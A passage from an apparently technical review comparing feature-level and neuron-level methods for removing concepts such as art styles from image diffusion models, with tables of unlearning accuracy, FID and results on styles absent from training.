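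Each token activates 32 features, and the transcoder's output is the sum of their decoder columns, weighted by activity, plus a constant. To remove a concept, the method pairs the features active for its token with those active for an empty prompt. If feature $i$ has activity $a_i$ for the concept and its partner $j$ has activity $e_j$ for the empty prompt, column $d_i$ becomes

$$d_i^{\text{new}}=\frac{e_j}{a_i}\,d_j.$$

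When the concept's token activates feature $i$ with strength $a_i$, the feature now contributes $e_jd_j$. The 32 contributions sum to the output for an empty prompt. The rewrite is itself a closed-form edit and takes a second or less.

BLOCK keeps a token's output exactly the same if the token activates none of the rewritten features. LocoEdit and UCE don't guarantee this, because they can move any embedding that overlaps with the target. But BLOCK rewrites every feature active for the target token, including any that "gogh" shares with other painters' names.

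The results were strong on newer models. On FLUX, unlearning accuracy for objects was 93.2%, and a classifier still recognised 96.6% of the other objects. On SD3.5, BLOCK removed fewer objects than UCE (68% against 84%) but preserved more of the others (93% against 82%).

On SD3.5, unlearning accuracy for styles rose from 37.9% in the unedited model to 69.6%. Recognition of other styles also rose, from 62.1% to 67.3%, although an edit that only removes something shouldn't improve it. The new layer was trained on prompts that named the ten test styles, which may have made those styles more distinct.

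Training the transcoders took about 100 minutes for SD3.5 and 90 for FLUX. They add 0.6 and 0.4 seconds, respectively, to the generation of each image. Kumar and colleagues stress that users can't detach the new layer, since the model can't process the prompt without it. But if the model's original weights are public, a user could put the old layer back.

### Are feature edits more precise?

Xiahou and colleagues' own comparison doesn't support their general conclusion against neuron-level edits, which they base largely on the loss of image quality under earlier methods. Each cell below gives the average unlearning accuracy for the same four concepts, then the FID for prompts without the removed concept.

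| | SD-XL | Stable Diffusion v1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ConceptPrune, which zeroes weights | 77.9% / 197 | 51.3% / 81 |
| SAeUron, which suppresses features | 42.1% / 47 | 97.4% / 267 |
| Xiahou and colleagues, who train towards corrected features | 89.2% / 43 | 95.4% / 82 |

On SD-XL, pruning weights changed other images far more than either feature-based method did. On v1.4, SAeUron, which is feature-based, caused by far the most change. Poor image quality is therefore not specific to neuron-level edits, so we can't conclude from it that neurons are the wrong unit.

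The method of Xiahou and colleagues did much better than ConceptPrune overall. On v1.4, for example, it removed far more at the same FID. But the methods differ in more than the unit they select. ConceptPrune zeroes 0.25% of SDXL-Turbo's U-Net weights, while Xiahou and colleagues train a block that holds 13.6% of them. A fairer test would train the same block twice, once towards outputs with the concept's features suppressed and once towards outputs with its most responsive neurons switched off.

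Xiahou and colleagues also measured precision inside the model by comparing the 20 most active features before and after each edit, for prompts with and without the concept. On a scale from 0 to 1, their own method scored 0.90, ConceptPrune 0.58 and UCE 0.57. A model would score 0.5 if the edit changed nothing or if it changed all 20 features for every prompt, so a score near 0.5 is ambiguous. The measure also favours a method trained to change those features, as Xiahou and colleagues partly acknowledge.

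Pruning resisted adversarial prompts better. Prompts from the UnlearnDiff attack brought back the removed concepts in an average of 8% of attempts after ConceptPrune and 13% after the method of Xiahou and colleagues. These prompts were optimised for an older model, so neither figure measures how well the edits would resist an attack designed for SDXL-Turbo.

The tests on SD3.5 favour features more clearly. Kumar and colleagues report 66.5% unlearning accuracy for styles with SAeUron, against 52.2% with ConceptPrune. Recognition of other styles was also higher with SAeUron, at 62.4% against 50.9%. This is the best evidence so far that features can be more selective than neurons, although ConceptPrune's settings came from a different kind of model.

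### Concepts missing from the training data

Features can be better units than neurons only if the autoencoder or transcoder has learned suitable ones. To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained a transcoder for SD3.5 on five of their ten styles and then removed each of the ten. Cywiński and Deja did the same with 25 of 50 styles in Stable Diffusion v1.5.

| | Removed style not recognised | Other styles recognised |
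|---|---|---|
| BLOCK, styles in the training data | 71.2% | 69.6% |
| BLOCK, styles absent from it | 52.6% | 51.0% |
| SAeUron, styles in the training data | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| SAeUron, styles absent from it | 51.0% | 67.4% |

The 52.6% for unseen styles is only about 15 points above the figure for unedited SD3.5, compared with 33 points for styles in the training data. Removing an unseen style also lowered recognition of other styles by 11 points, so it harmed them almost as much as the target.

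An owner who receives a request from a little-known artist may therefore have to retrain the autoencoder or transcoder before making the edit. For BLOCK on SD3.5, retraining would increase the total time from less than a second to about 100 minutes.
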